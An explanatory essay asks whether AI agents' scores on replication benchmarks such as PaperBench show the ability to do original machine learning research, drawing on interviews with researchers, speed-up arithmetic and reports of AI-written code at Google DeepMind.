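# Whether reproducing published machine learning results measures the ability to do original research

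## What a replication task asks and what original research adds

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get better at a task by training on data, and nearly all current AI systems are built with it. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train a program, writes the code, compares the result with existing methods and publishes the numbers in a paper. Replicating the paper means independently running its experiments again to see whether they give the same results. Scientists have long done this to check one another's work. More recently, AI developers and outside researchers have also used replication to test AI systems, by giving a system a published paper and seeing how much of the work it can reproduce.

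Interest in replication scores comes largely from forecasting. Many forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation of systems would then help to build the next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observe that forecasts of explosive progress depend on this step. Nobody can directly measure how near it is. The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), described the usual method as extending trends in past data, and complained that the data tend to be whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Replication appeals to forecasters because it is recognisably research work.

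The scores may also matter to safety policy. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) proposes its replication test as a possible measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a high score means that a system could do original research, forecasters should move their predicted dates earlier as scores rise, and companies have reason to tighten their precautions. Rising scores justify much smaller changes if they show only that a system can carry out a detailed plan.

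### What the agent gets and what it hands in

The systems tested on replication tasks are AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code) with tools that let them act over many steps. An agent writes a file, runs it, reads the error message, edits the file and runs it again, for hours if necessary, without a person directing each step.

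In a replication task, an agent gets a published paper and must reproduce the results by writing its own code. In PaperBench, for instance, the agent receives the paper, clarifications from the paper's authors, web access and a computer with a graphics processor for training models. It may not look at the authors' code. It submits a folder of code with one master script, which the examiners run on a fresh machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

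The instructions to the agent include a toy example in which a paper reports using a short program to count the letter r in "strawberry" and finding three. A successful replication would consist of a counting program, a script that runs it, and an output file, produced by the script, with a 3 in it. The real tasks have the same structure, but Starace and colleagues estimate that each would take a human expert several days or more.

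Other tests go by similar names but demand less. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how much of the original work the agent receives. In some, the agent only scores a finished reproduction. In others, it runs the original code or fills in the missing parts of a mostly complete program. Giving the agent more makes grading easier but makes the task less like replication. The dispute over research ability concerns the most demanding tests, where the agent starts with the paper and an empty folder.

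### The stages of a project

Original research means choosing a question, finding an answer nobody has supplied, and judging whether that answer is sound and worth having. In an invented example, a team has a program that recognises animals in wildlife photographs but makes many mistakes on pictures taken at night. The table follows the team's work from there, and its last column shows how much of each stage an agent replicating the resulting paper would go through.

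| Stage | In the invented project | Exercised by replication? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The team picks night pictures over a dozen other weaknesses | Not at all |
| Forming hypotheses | It suspects that the program relies on colour, which night pictures lack | Partly: the main hypothesis comes with the paper, but the agent must guess at causes when its own runs go wrong |
| Designing experiments | It will train one copy on colour pictures and one on grey versions, then compare them at night | Partly: the comparison comes with the paper, and the agent settles details that the authors left out |
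| Implementing | It prepares the pictures, writes the training code and runs it | Fully |
| Debugging | It finds that half the grey pictures loaded upside down | Fully |
| Interpreting | The grey-trained copy does better, and the team asks whether colour is the reason or whether that copy simply trained for longer | Partly: the agent compares its numbers with the published ones and already has the authors' explanation |
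| Deciding whether the result matters | It asks whether the gain is large enough and new enough to deserve anyone's attention | Not at all |
| Writing up | It writes the paper | Not at all, apart from a short note on the code |

Two terms describe parts of this table. *Ideation* means proposing hypotheses, methods or whole projects. *Research engineering* means writing, running, monitoring and debugging experiments once someone has decided what to test.

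Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they described moving back and forth between stages rather than following the table's rows in order. A researcher coding up an idea runs into a bug or an odd result, thinks of possible causes, and devises a small experiment to tell them apart. This is a complete research cycle within one step of a larger one, and sometimes the odd result changes the larger question too. The entry for forming hypotheses is "partly" because an agent replicating the night-picture paper would go through many of these small cycles but would never have to come up with the idea about colour.

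The entry "fully" for debugging also needs qualifying, because an agent replicating a paper usually has the published numbers, and a large mismatch strongly suggests that its code is still wrong. The original team had no such check, so when the grey-trained copy did unexpectedly well, the result could have been a discovery or a mistake.

### Gaps, taste and two kinds of validity

*Underspecification* is the gap between what a paper states and what someone must decide in order to rerun its experiments. Suppose the night-picture team wrote that they trained the program "until accuracy stopped improving". The replicator would have to choose how many rounds without improvement to allow before stopping and which pictures to measure accuracy on, and a wrong choice might make the effect vanish. Some omissions are much bigger. One of Owen's interviewees said that a typical research paper would leave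 out much of their work, because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters.

*Research taste* is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and when to persist, change course or stop. Suppose that after two weeks, accuracy at night has barely changed. One researcher wants to try a tenth variant of the colour idea. Another has noticed that most of the errors come from a single brand of camera, and wants to drop colour and investigate the camera instead. No formula settles who is right, and they may not find out for months. Misjudging the choice of topic does the most damage. Another interviewee told Owen that an uninteresting or unimportant topic ruins the rest of the project.

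The other two terms come from psychological testing. *Construct validity* is how far a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) for language models and found that only 53 per cent of the articles introducing them offered evidence on construct validity. One of its examples is GSM8K, a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning in which a model answers grade-school word problems and is scored on exact matches with the right answers. Whether a high score shows mathematical reasoning depends on how well such problems represent the whole ability. An exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

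*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts some other performance. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) calls that performance the criterion measure, which can be success in real life or a later outcome. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one kind of evidence for construct validity, and a good test often has both. But a test can forecast an ability that it does not require, and research on how children learn to read has an example.

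Yinon, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *Kindergarten predictors of dyslexia pathways in Hebrew*, followed 515 children from kindergarten to Grade 4. In kindergarten, each child named 50 pictures of common objects as fast as possible, and then the colours of 50 circles. Although the task involved no reading, children who took longer over it tended to read fewer words correctly in timed tests in Grade 1 (a correlation of −0.33) and Grade 4 (−0.34). On this scale, 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in reading associated with naming speed, about 11 or 12 per cent, so the prediction is modest.

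A predictor need not be a cause, either. Hulme and Snowling (2014), in *The interface between spoken and written language*, report that practice at rapid letter naming does not reliably improve reading, or even naming speed. Naming speed may reflect something else that reading also depends on. Yinon and colleagues could establish the link between naming speed and reading only by measuring both in the same children. The equivalent for replication would be to compare agents' replication scores with how well the same agents do original research.

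### The two arguments

The case against treating replication scores as a sign of research ability runs like this:

1. Original research requires choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it, recognising when an approach has failed, and judging whether the answer is worth having.
2. By the time a paper is out, its authors have made these choices and thrown away the alternatives, and reviewers have judged the result worth publishing.
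3. An agent that receives the paper receives the outcome of those choices. It could therefore replicate the paper perfectly without being able to make them.
4. Skill at carrying out a plan does not bring with it the skill of making one. Agents can become excellent at coding experiments and stay poor at choosing them.
5. A badly chosen project yields little of value, however well somebody executes it.
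6. Therefore, success at replication is weak evidence that an agent can do original research.

The first premise is close to Kirgis and colleagues' list of what agents cannot learn by raising a fixed score, which includes choosing candidate hypotheses and recognising when to start over. The fourth premise is meant to block the reply that replication tests can predict the ability to do original research even if they involve no choice of question, much as naming coloured circles predicts reading ability.

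The opposing case starts from the daily work of researchers:

1. Most of the labour in empirical machine learning is research engineering.
2. A replication task demands that labour in full, from an empty folder to finished results.
3. A paper is a compressed record of the research behind it, and some of what a replicator needs is missing.
4. To recover what is missing, the replicator must form hypotheses about what would make the experiment work, test them, interpret the outcome and decide what to try next on a limited budget.
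5. An original project calls on these same skills. It leaves more unspecified than a replication does, and the difference is one of degree.
6. Therefore, success at replication is strong evidence that an agent can do original research: directly for the larger part of the work, and through shared skills for the rest.

This argument comes mainly from Falck and colleagues, who write that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind a discovery, so nobody can recover all of that research from the paper alone. In their view, the skills for filling in vague details "may be the very same skills" that an agent would need to design its own experiments. They add that many human researchers begin by replicating existing results and are better placed to do original work once they have mastered replication. Starace and colleagues conclude more mildly that a model that did very well on their own test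 would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research tasks.

People on either side can accept that the replicator never chooses the problem, that papers omit details, and that engineering fills most of the working day. They disagree about whether an agent that can fill the gaps in someone else's finished plan can also make a good plan of its own, which is where the fourth premise of the first argument conflicts with the fifth premise of the second. They also disagree about how to weigh the parts of research. Measuring by hours of labour favours the second argument, since engineering takes up so many of them. The first argument assumes that choosing the wrong question can make a whole project fail, even if the choice took only an afternoon.

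## PaperBench: which decisions the paper has already made for the agent

PaperBench is a concrete way to check the claim that a replicating agent only carries out someone else's plan. OpenAI released it in April 2025. It uses 20 papers selected for a spotlight or a talk at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues divided the replication work into 8,316 small requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

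Some features of PaperBench make the agent's job close to following instructions. Starace and colleagues kept only papers detailed enough to replicate from the text, and clarifications from each paper's authors fill some of the remaining gaps. Experiments that appear only in a paper's appendix do not count. A conference had also selected every paper, so the agent never receives a project that should be abandoned.

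Other features leave the agent more to do. It may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for breaking this rule. The agent does not see the list of requirements, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter most. The instructions say that the agent may not have time for everything and should set priorities.

The requirements come in three types. A *code development* requirement is met if the submitted code correctly implements some step. An *execution* requirement is met if that step ran when the examiners started the agent's master script. A *result match* requirement is met if the output agrees with the paper within a reasonable margin. Only 566 of the 8,316 are result match requirements. The others give partial credit to agents that complete only part of the replication.

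### A paper about forgetting

One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024), shows how much its authors had settled before any agent saw it. The paper studies a side effect of correcting language models. If a model gives a wrong answer, its developers can train it a little more on the right one. This usually fixes the error, but the model may then fail on other examples it used to get right, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In one case, Jin and Ren corrected a model's answer to an exam question about research methods, and the model then wrongly classified two questions about losing weight quickly as different, although it had recognised them as duplicates before.

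The usual remedy is to mix some old examples, mostly chosen at random, into the new training. Jin and Ren asked whether they could forecast which old examples a given correction would make the model forget, so that developers could mix in those instead. Few people had worked on this. Jin and Ren could have chosen a different question, since other researchers were editing facts inside models or adding new components to patch errors.

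Next they needed ways of making the forecast. Their baseline simply flags old examples that earlier corrections had often damaged. Two other methods use *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. Jin and Ren had noticed that when a correction shifts the logits on the new question, part of the shift carries over to old examples and can flip their answers. One logit method learns how much carries over from the similarity of the two examples, and the other estimates it from the model's existing internal representations. The last method gives up on explaining the damage and learns to predict it directly. It converts each example into a list of numbers, *h*, and calculates

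probability that correction *i* damages example *j* = σ(*h<sub>j</sub>* · *h<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product *h<sub>j</sub>* · *h<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly the two examples interact, and training adjusts the *h*s to make the forecasts accurate. The last term, *b<sub>j</sub>*, is the *frequency prior*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of past corrections that damaged example *j* to those that did not. If 5 corrections out of 100 damaged the example, *b<sub>j</sub>* is log(5/95), or about −2.9, and the formula gives 5 per cent when the product is zero. The product then only has to capture how this pair differs from example *j*'s usual rate of damage.

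Jin and Ren also chose three models and 3,600 old examples, 100 from each of 36 tasks. For one model, BART0, they collected new errors from the same task collection, P3, using a part the model had not trained on. The other two models, both versions of FLAN-T5, had trained on that part too, so Jin and Ren took those models' errors from a broad multiple-choice exam.

They also had to choose a metric, and they picked F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the method flagged. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the models forgot only 1 to 10 per cent of the old examples, so a method that never flagged anything would have been right at least 90 per cent of the time.

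Finally, they designed an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see whether it was helping. When they removed the frequency prior, F1 fell by between 0.6 and 2 points in all seven combinations of model, data and training method.

The paper also reports a partial failure. The logit method with a learned part was attractive because it partly explained why forgetting happens, and it beat the baseline on BART0. On the FLAN-T5 models, however, it did worse than the baseline in four of five set-ups. Jin and Ren had to judge whether this was a bug or a real limit of the method, and they needed another method that worked. An agent replicating the paper can read in the abstract that the method fails on these models, so if its own version fails there too, that version is probably correct.

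### What the requirements leave open

This paper has 921 requirements, of which 872 concern writing code, 28 running it and 21 matching results. Starace and colleagues quote one requirement of each type. The table paraphrases these three, and its last column gives examples of decisions an agent might still face.

| Type | Requirement | What the paper settles | What the agent might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
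| Code development | Write code that has BART0 answer the P3 test questions, marks the answers by exact match and builds the training and test sets of errors | The model, the questions, the marking rule and the use of the errors | How to load and format the questions, and whether a stray capital letter makes an answer wrong |
| Execution | Run the last forecasting method without its frequency prior in every set-up in the main results table, and record F1 | The component to remove, the set-ups and the metric | The order of the runs, how to fit them on one graphics processor, and what to drop if time runs short |
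| Result match | Show that removing the prior lowers average F1 in every set-up | The direction of the effect | Where to look for the fault if F1 rises instead |

Most of the decisions in the last column are about engineering, but the one about results can require diagnosis. In the set-up with the smallest effect, removing the prior lowered F1 from 67.8 to 67.2, and chance differences between training runs could plausibly reverse a gap of that size. An agent that sees F1 rise instead has to think of possible causes, such as calculating the prior from the wrong examples or stopping training too early, and test them one at a time. Falck and colleagues would count this as practice for original research.

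The agent knows what result to look for, so it can keep changing its code until removing the prior lowers F1, and under PaperBench's rules it gets credit for doing so. If Jin and Ren had adjusted their ablation until it came out as they hoped, the result would not have been evidence that the prior helps.

### The cost of finding the idea

Papers rarely show how many other ideas their authors tried and dropped, but a replicator can skip the work that went into them. Suppose a team tries 30 ideas, each taking 40 hours to code and test, and only the last one works. The team spends 30 × 40 = 1,200 hours. A replicator who codes only the successful idea spends 40 hours, one-thirtieth as much. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the replicator would also have to code the methods the paper uses for comparison.

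The replicator also knows that the idea works, which matters when a first run goes badly. Suppose that bugs spoil half of all first runs, so a good idea has a 50 per cent chance of looking useless at first, while a bad idea always looks useless. The team starts out giving each idea a 1 in 30 chance of being good. After a failed run, that chance becomes

(1/30 × 1/2) ÷ (1/30 × 1/2 + 29/30) = 1/59

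or a little under 2 per cent. For the replicator it is still 100 per cent, so it makes sense to keep hunting for the bug. The team cannot afford to be so patient with every idea. Another 40 hours of debugging on each of the 29 bad ones would add 1,160 hours and nearly double the cost of the project. But if the team drops every idea after one failed run, it has an even chance of throwing away the only good one. Much of research taste lies in handling this dilemma well, and the replicator never faces it.

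The calculation has a weakness as an argument about ability, because it counts hours of work. An agent that can replicate one paper might be able to work through all 30 ideas by itself, and at low cost. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one agent system on the PaperBench papers for an average of about $12 per paper, so 30 attempts at that price would cost less than $400.

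Brute force would succeed, though, only if the list contained a good idea and the agent could recognise success without a published result to compare with. If the list had 3,000 ideas, or if half of the apparent successes were flukes, the ability to run many experiments would help much less. The search argument therefore depends on how well agents draw up the list and interpret the results. PaperBench reveals little about either skill, because the original researchers have already cut the list down to what worked.

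### Trained researchers attempt the same task

People with research training had trouble replicating the papers, which suggests that the papers had not settled all the hard decisions. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, graded them after a week, and let only the best attempt on each paper continue. On three of the papers, the best attempt reached 48 hours of work, and these three attempts scored 41.4 per cent on average. OpenAI's model o1, from December 2024, scored 26.6 per cent on the same three papers.

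In the early hours, o1 scored higher than the people because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score hardly improved after the first hour of the 36-hour run. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and moved ahead after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could not work out how to improve what it had already written.

This suggests that replication takes more than carrying out a plan. The people and the model had the same plan, but the people did better in the later stage, when they had to find out what was wrong with a half-working program and decide what to fix next. A paper cannot specify these decisions in advance. They are still smaller than the decisions Jin and Ren faced, because the goal of a replication never changes.

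The comparison somewhat favours the people. They worked on papers they felt confident about, could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and were scored on the best of three attempts, whereas the o1 scores over time are averages of repeated runs. With only three papers, the exact size of the gap means little. The difference in timing is more informative, and Starace and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of agents and experts on research engineering found the same pattern.

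Even the best human attempts left most of the work undone, meeting 72.4 per cent of the requirements for writing code, 20.4 per cent of those for running it and only 8.9 per cent of those for matching results. The figures for o1's 36-hour run were 42.4, 7.4 and 1.4 per cent. People with years of research training therefore failed to reproduce most of the results in papers they had felt confident about replicating. If they can do original research, as their training suggests, a low score within a time limit is poor evidence that an agent cannot.

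### Writing the code and getting the result

The full test is expensive to run, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the agent's code and grades only the code development requirements. For o1, they found a correlation of 0.48 between scores on the two versions, which they call weak. The code-only score therefore accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the full score. On the best-fit line, 10 extra points on code alone go with only 4.5 extra points on the full test.

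Getting a program to run and produce the right numbers seems to take skills that writing plausible code does not. Both versions come with the same plan, so if replication were mostly a matter of turning a plan into code, the correlation between their scores should be higher than 0.48. The true link may be even weaker, because the code requirements count towards both scores and push the correlation up.

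The same figure is also a reason to doubt that replication scores predict the ability to do original research. Code-Dev and the full test share their papers and many of their requirements, yet scores on one predict scores on the other poorly. Original research differs from replication much more than Code-Dev differs from the full test. But neither inference is strong, because the figure comes from a single model whose scores on the same paper varied widely between runs, and such noise lowers any correlation.

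The distinction matters because code-only scores are now much higher than full ones. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7 per cent on Code-Dev for a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who mistook this for a score on the full test would greatly overestimate how close agents were to replicating whole papers.

Starace and colleagues are fairly careful about what PaperBench measures. They propose it as a measure of autonomy and hope it will also help people understand the "AI engineering capabilities" of agents. They say it does not capture every aspect of real research and call it one piece of a broader set of evaluations. They also separate replicating a technique from refining and improving it, and they expect greater risks from models that can do both. The limitations they list are the small number of papers, the labour of writing requirements, the cost, mistakes by the language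 model that does the grading, and the chance that future models will have seen the original authors' code in training. But they do not mention that the agent never chooses a question. This omission matters somewhat in practice because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) includes a ten-paper version of PaperBench among its tests for AI self-improvement.

### How scores have changed

The first PaperBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the main experiment of 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0 per cent, o1 scored 13.2 and the other four models scored below 10. Most of the models often stopped early, saying they had finished or hit a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1. The scores evidently depended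 a good deal on how the testers set up the agent.

In spring 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that their system, AiScientist, scored 33.7 per cent on the full test using GLM-5, an openly available Chinese model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's own coding tool, scored 29.5 per cent. These numbers probably understate what agents can do now, because stronger models have come out since. They are also not strictly comparable with the 2025 scores, because Chen and colleagues used a different grading model and gave the agents 24 hours instead of 12. Scores on a single paper show little about how capable an agent is. On the forgetting paper, AiScientist scored 30.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 9.4, while the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had averaged 29.7 under the original grader.

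GLM-5 scored only 22.6 per cent in the simple set-up from 2025, so AiScientist added 11 points without any change to the model. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to splitting the work among specialised agents and having them keep plans, experiment logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files, so that an agent returning to the project can see what others have tried. When they removed the shared files, the score fell by 6.4 points, and most of the harm came in later rounds of improvement, the stage at which o1 had stalled in 2025. Good record-keeping would help an original project too, but it would not improve the idea behind it. This kind of increase shows better research engineering, and a forecaster would be wrong to read it as progress in generating ideas.

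The newest models have produced high partial scores on a related test without completing many replications. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 experiments, mostly from outside machine learning, in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1 per cent of the available credit on average but scored above 90 per cent, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten combinations of model and software that UniPat AI tried passed that threshold. Agents often built and ran a reasonable simulation, then failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim. This step is the closest of the graded stages to original research, where researchers must also judge whether their evidence is good enough, and the agents had trouble with it even though the paper had already stated the claim.

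## Interviews and time records: how much of research is implementation and debugging

An agent that builds a working simulation but cannot show that it supports the paper's claim has still done most of the project, measured in hours of work. The case for taking replication scores seriously relies on counting hours, and Owen's 2024 interviews for Epoch AI support the claim that engineering fills most of researchers' working day. Whether the share of hours is useful for forecasting AI progress is a separate question. The experience of AI companies offers a partial test, because by 2026 they were writing a large share of their code with AI.

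### What eight researchers said about their time

Owen looked for people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Of the eight who took part, three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Four had experience developing large language models.

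Each interview lasted an hour. Owen asked the participants to describe a typical day and to predict which of their tasks AI might take over within five years. He then showed them two proposed tests for AI agents and asked how much of their own work an agent could do if it passed.

Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that a fairly complex training method would probably need five rounds of debugging, and that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another had spent at least a month coding different versions of one component of a language model. A third interviewee said that people in AI who do no engineering themselves are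 almost always managing people who do.

These are recollections, because Owen did not measure anyone's hours. He also found it unclear how to time planning, since it overlaps with reading and with designing experiments. A researcher who works out what to try next while fixing a bug is planning and debugging at once, but will probably remember the time as debugging.

Owen's two write-ups also differ on how researchers' work changes with seniority. According to the full report, senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into management. According to the shorter version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), engineering remained a core part of the work even for them. This matters because senior people usually make the biggest decisions about what to study. If they do little engineering, an average over all staff doesn't show that their work looks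 very unlike a replication task.

Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to get real figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried something related. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent. But she did so to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains, and the transcripts leave out the hours people spend thinking or talking away from the agent. The interviews are good evidence that engineering takes longer than planning, but they cannot support a precise figure such as 80 per cent.

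### Where the participants disagreed

In one of the two proposed tests, an agent must modify a language model's *attention*, the mechanism that relates each word to the other words in a text, so that it needs less computation. The agent makes the change in existing code, retrains the model and reports how well it performs. Five participants thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments like this would speed up AI research significantly, and one of them said it would automate 60 per cent of their time. The other three expected little effect, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

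In the other test, an agent must find a timing error in code that runs on a graphics processor. Here six participants expected a meaningful gain and two did not. A sceptic pointed out that this bug at least produces an error message. The worst bugs produce no message, only mathematically wrong results.

The same sceptic doubted that researchers should hand over implementation at all. When researchers do something for the first time, writing the code shows them every decision they have to make, and they need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. This makes it harder to separate the thinking in research from the coding. It also gives some support to people who take replication seriously as a measure of research ability, since an agent that writes all the code for a paper faces many of the same decisions.

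Another participant raised the problem of reliability. If an agent tries a new model design and reports that it failed, the researcher does not know whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. Checking may use up the time the agent saved.

The participants' forecasts for the next five years were just as divided. Two expected modest help with routine coding, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent "pretty optimistic". Four expected steadily better assistants but little full automation. The other two predicted that agents would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description.

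That last prediction has come true in much less than five years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Most participants had expected this to take longer. But all eight had expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses or analysing results. If they were right about the order, replication scores should rise well before agents become good at original research, and a forecaster who treats replication and original research as one ability will predict automated research too early.

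### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Two people can agree that AI has automated most of "engineering" but mean different things, because the label is so broad. In 2026, Epoch AI proposed replacing such labels with a detailed list of tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation. O\*NET describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries are too broad for AI research. For example, the first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

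Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, has separate tasks for monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters, and keeping models available to the public. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It made finer divisions among tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to try a training recipe at larger scale, because people disagree most about those tasks.

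Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI admits its ratings are subjective.

The list would help readers interpret a replication score by showing which tasks the test covers and which it leaves out. The fraction of tasks that AI has automated would be harder to interpret. If AI reached the top rating on 48 of 60 tasks, that would be 80 per cent of the tasks, but it might be only 30 per cent of the hours if the other 12 were long. Epoch AI also recognises that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate before progress sped up sharply.

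### Hours, difficulty and what limits progress

The claim that research is mostly engineering can mean that engineering takes most of the hours, that it accounts for most of the difficulty, or that it is the main limit on progress. Each meaning needs different evidence, and the interviews directly support only the one about hours.

A task's difficulty depends on how many people or agents can do it at all, however long it takes. One of Owen's participants described watching over training runs as very labour-intensive, but this work need not be hard. Choosing a topic may take only an afternoon, yet most people who try may fail. Engineering can be hard too, as the low human scores on PaperBench show. Still, the participants' reasons for doubting automation included novelty, deep reasoning and open-ended planning, which they connected mainly with forming hypotheses and interpreting results.

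Speeding up a single stage and measuring how much sooner the results arrive would show whether that stage limits progress. If the team with the night pictures cuts 30 hours of coding from a week when its training run will finish on Friday regardless, it saves most of its labour but gets its results no sooner. A project can also fail after the engineering has gone well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors still rejected both results.

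A replication task may cover most of the hours spent in research without covering most of the difficulty, and agents that do well on it may or may not speed up the field. A simple formula relates the share of hours to the speed of a whole project.

### The speed-up from automating engineering

Let *s* be the share of a project's time that goes to work AI can accelerate, and let *k* be the factor by which AI accelerates it. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, the accelerated part now takes *s*/*k* and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The new speed, relative to the old one, is

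speed-up = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Take *s* = 0.8, meaning that engineering fills four-fifths of the project. If AI makes engineering five times faster, the speed-up is

1/(0.2 + 0.8/5) = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8

If *k* is unlimited, engineering takes no time and the project goes 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. No improvement in coding can raise this limit, because the remaining fifth of the work takes as long as before. That fifth is planning, which would then take up the whole project.

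Under the same formula, the estimates from Owen's participants give very different speed-ups. For the one who expected to hand over 60 per cent of their time, instant engineering would give a speed-up of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The sceptic spoke of hours or days in a project of several months. If that means 5 working days out of 60, the speed-up is only 60/55, or about 1.09. Forecasts that start from automated engineering therefore depend heavily on the share of research time that engineering takes up, which Owen's interviews did not measure.

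Even if engineering takes up most research hours, replication is not a good test of the rest of the job. With *s*, the share of hours spent on engineering, at 0.8, agents that had mastered only engineering would make research up to five times faster, but they would still need people to choose every project. A forecaster could therefore take high replication scores very seriously as a sign of acceleration and still doubt that the agents can do original research.

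### Waiting for compute

The calculation so far counts only the time people spend working. Machine learning projects can also spend a good deal of calendar time waiting for computers to become available or to finish training a model. Three of Owen's participants thought that a shortage of computing power, or *compute*, could hold back automation even after agents are capable enough.

The table compares two versions of a hypothetical ten-week project, one with no waiting and one with four weeks of it. In both, engineering makes up 80 per cent of the work people do. In the last row, agents also make the training code more efficient and cut the waiting to two weeks.

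| Ten-week project | Engineering 5 times faster | Engineering takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting: 8 weeks of engineering, 2 of other work | 3.6 weeks (2.8 times faster) | 2.0 weeks (5 times faster) |
| 4 weeks of waiting, 4.8 of engineering, 1.2 of other work | 6.2 weeks (1.6 times faster) | 5.2 weeks (1.9 times faster) |
| The same, but agents halve the waiting | 4.2 weeks (2.4 times faster) | 3.2 weeks (3.1 times faster) |

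With four weeks of waiting, a project would not go twice as fast even if the engineering were instant. But compute is not a fixed obstacle, as the last row shows, because agents can do the research engineering that makes code run faster.

A researcher could also start a second project while waiting for the first, as long as there are spare processors. Suppose a team's computers can run 20 experiments a month, and the team used to prepare 15. Agents now let it prepare 75. It can run only 20 of these, a gain of one-third, and the queue grows by 55 every month. The team's results now depend mainly on which 20 it picks, so research taste matters more than it did when the team could run everything it prepared.

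The team could avoid choosing by shrinking each experiment until all 75 fit on its computers, but this works only for questions that small experiments can settle. One of Owen's participants noted that some important methods had worked only at larger scale.

### Code written by AI and progress at Google DeepMind

By 2026 AI was doing much of the coding at leading companies, so we can compare its share of the code with the pace of progress. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that AI wrote over 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75 per cent) rose from nearly 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September.

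These figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Yet the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

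One likely reason is that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to guide the AI or contribute. If guiding and checking take up most of the time saved, *k* is small. If *s* is 0.8 and engineering is only 1.25 times faster, the whole project goes about 1.2 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.64)), and a gain that small would be hard to see in a capability index.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different account. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a significant factor in the company's improved position (cited in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

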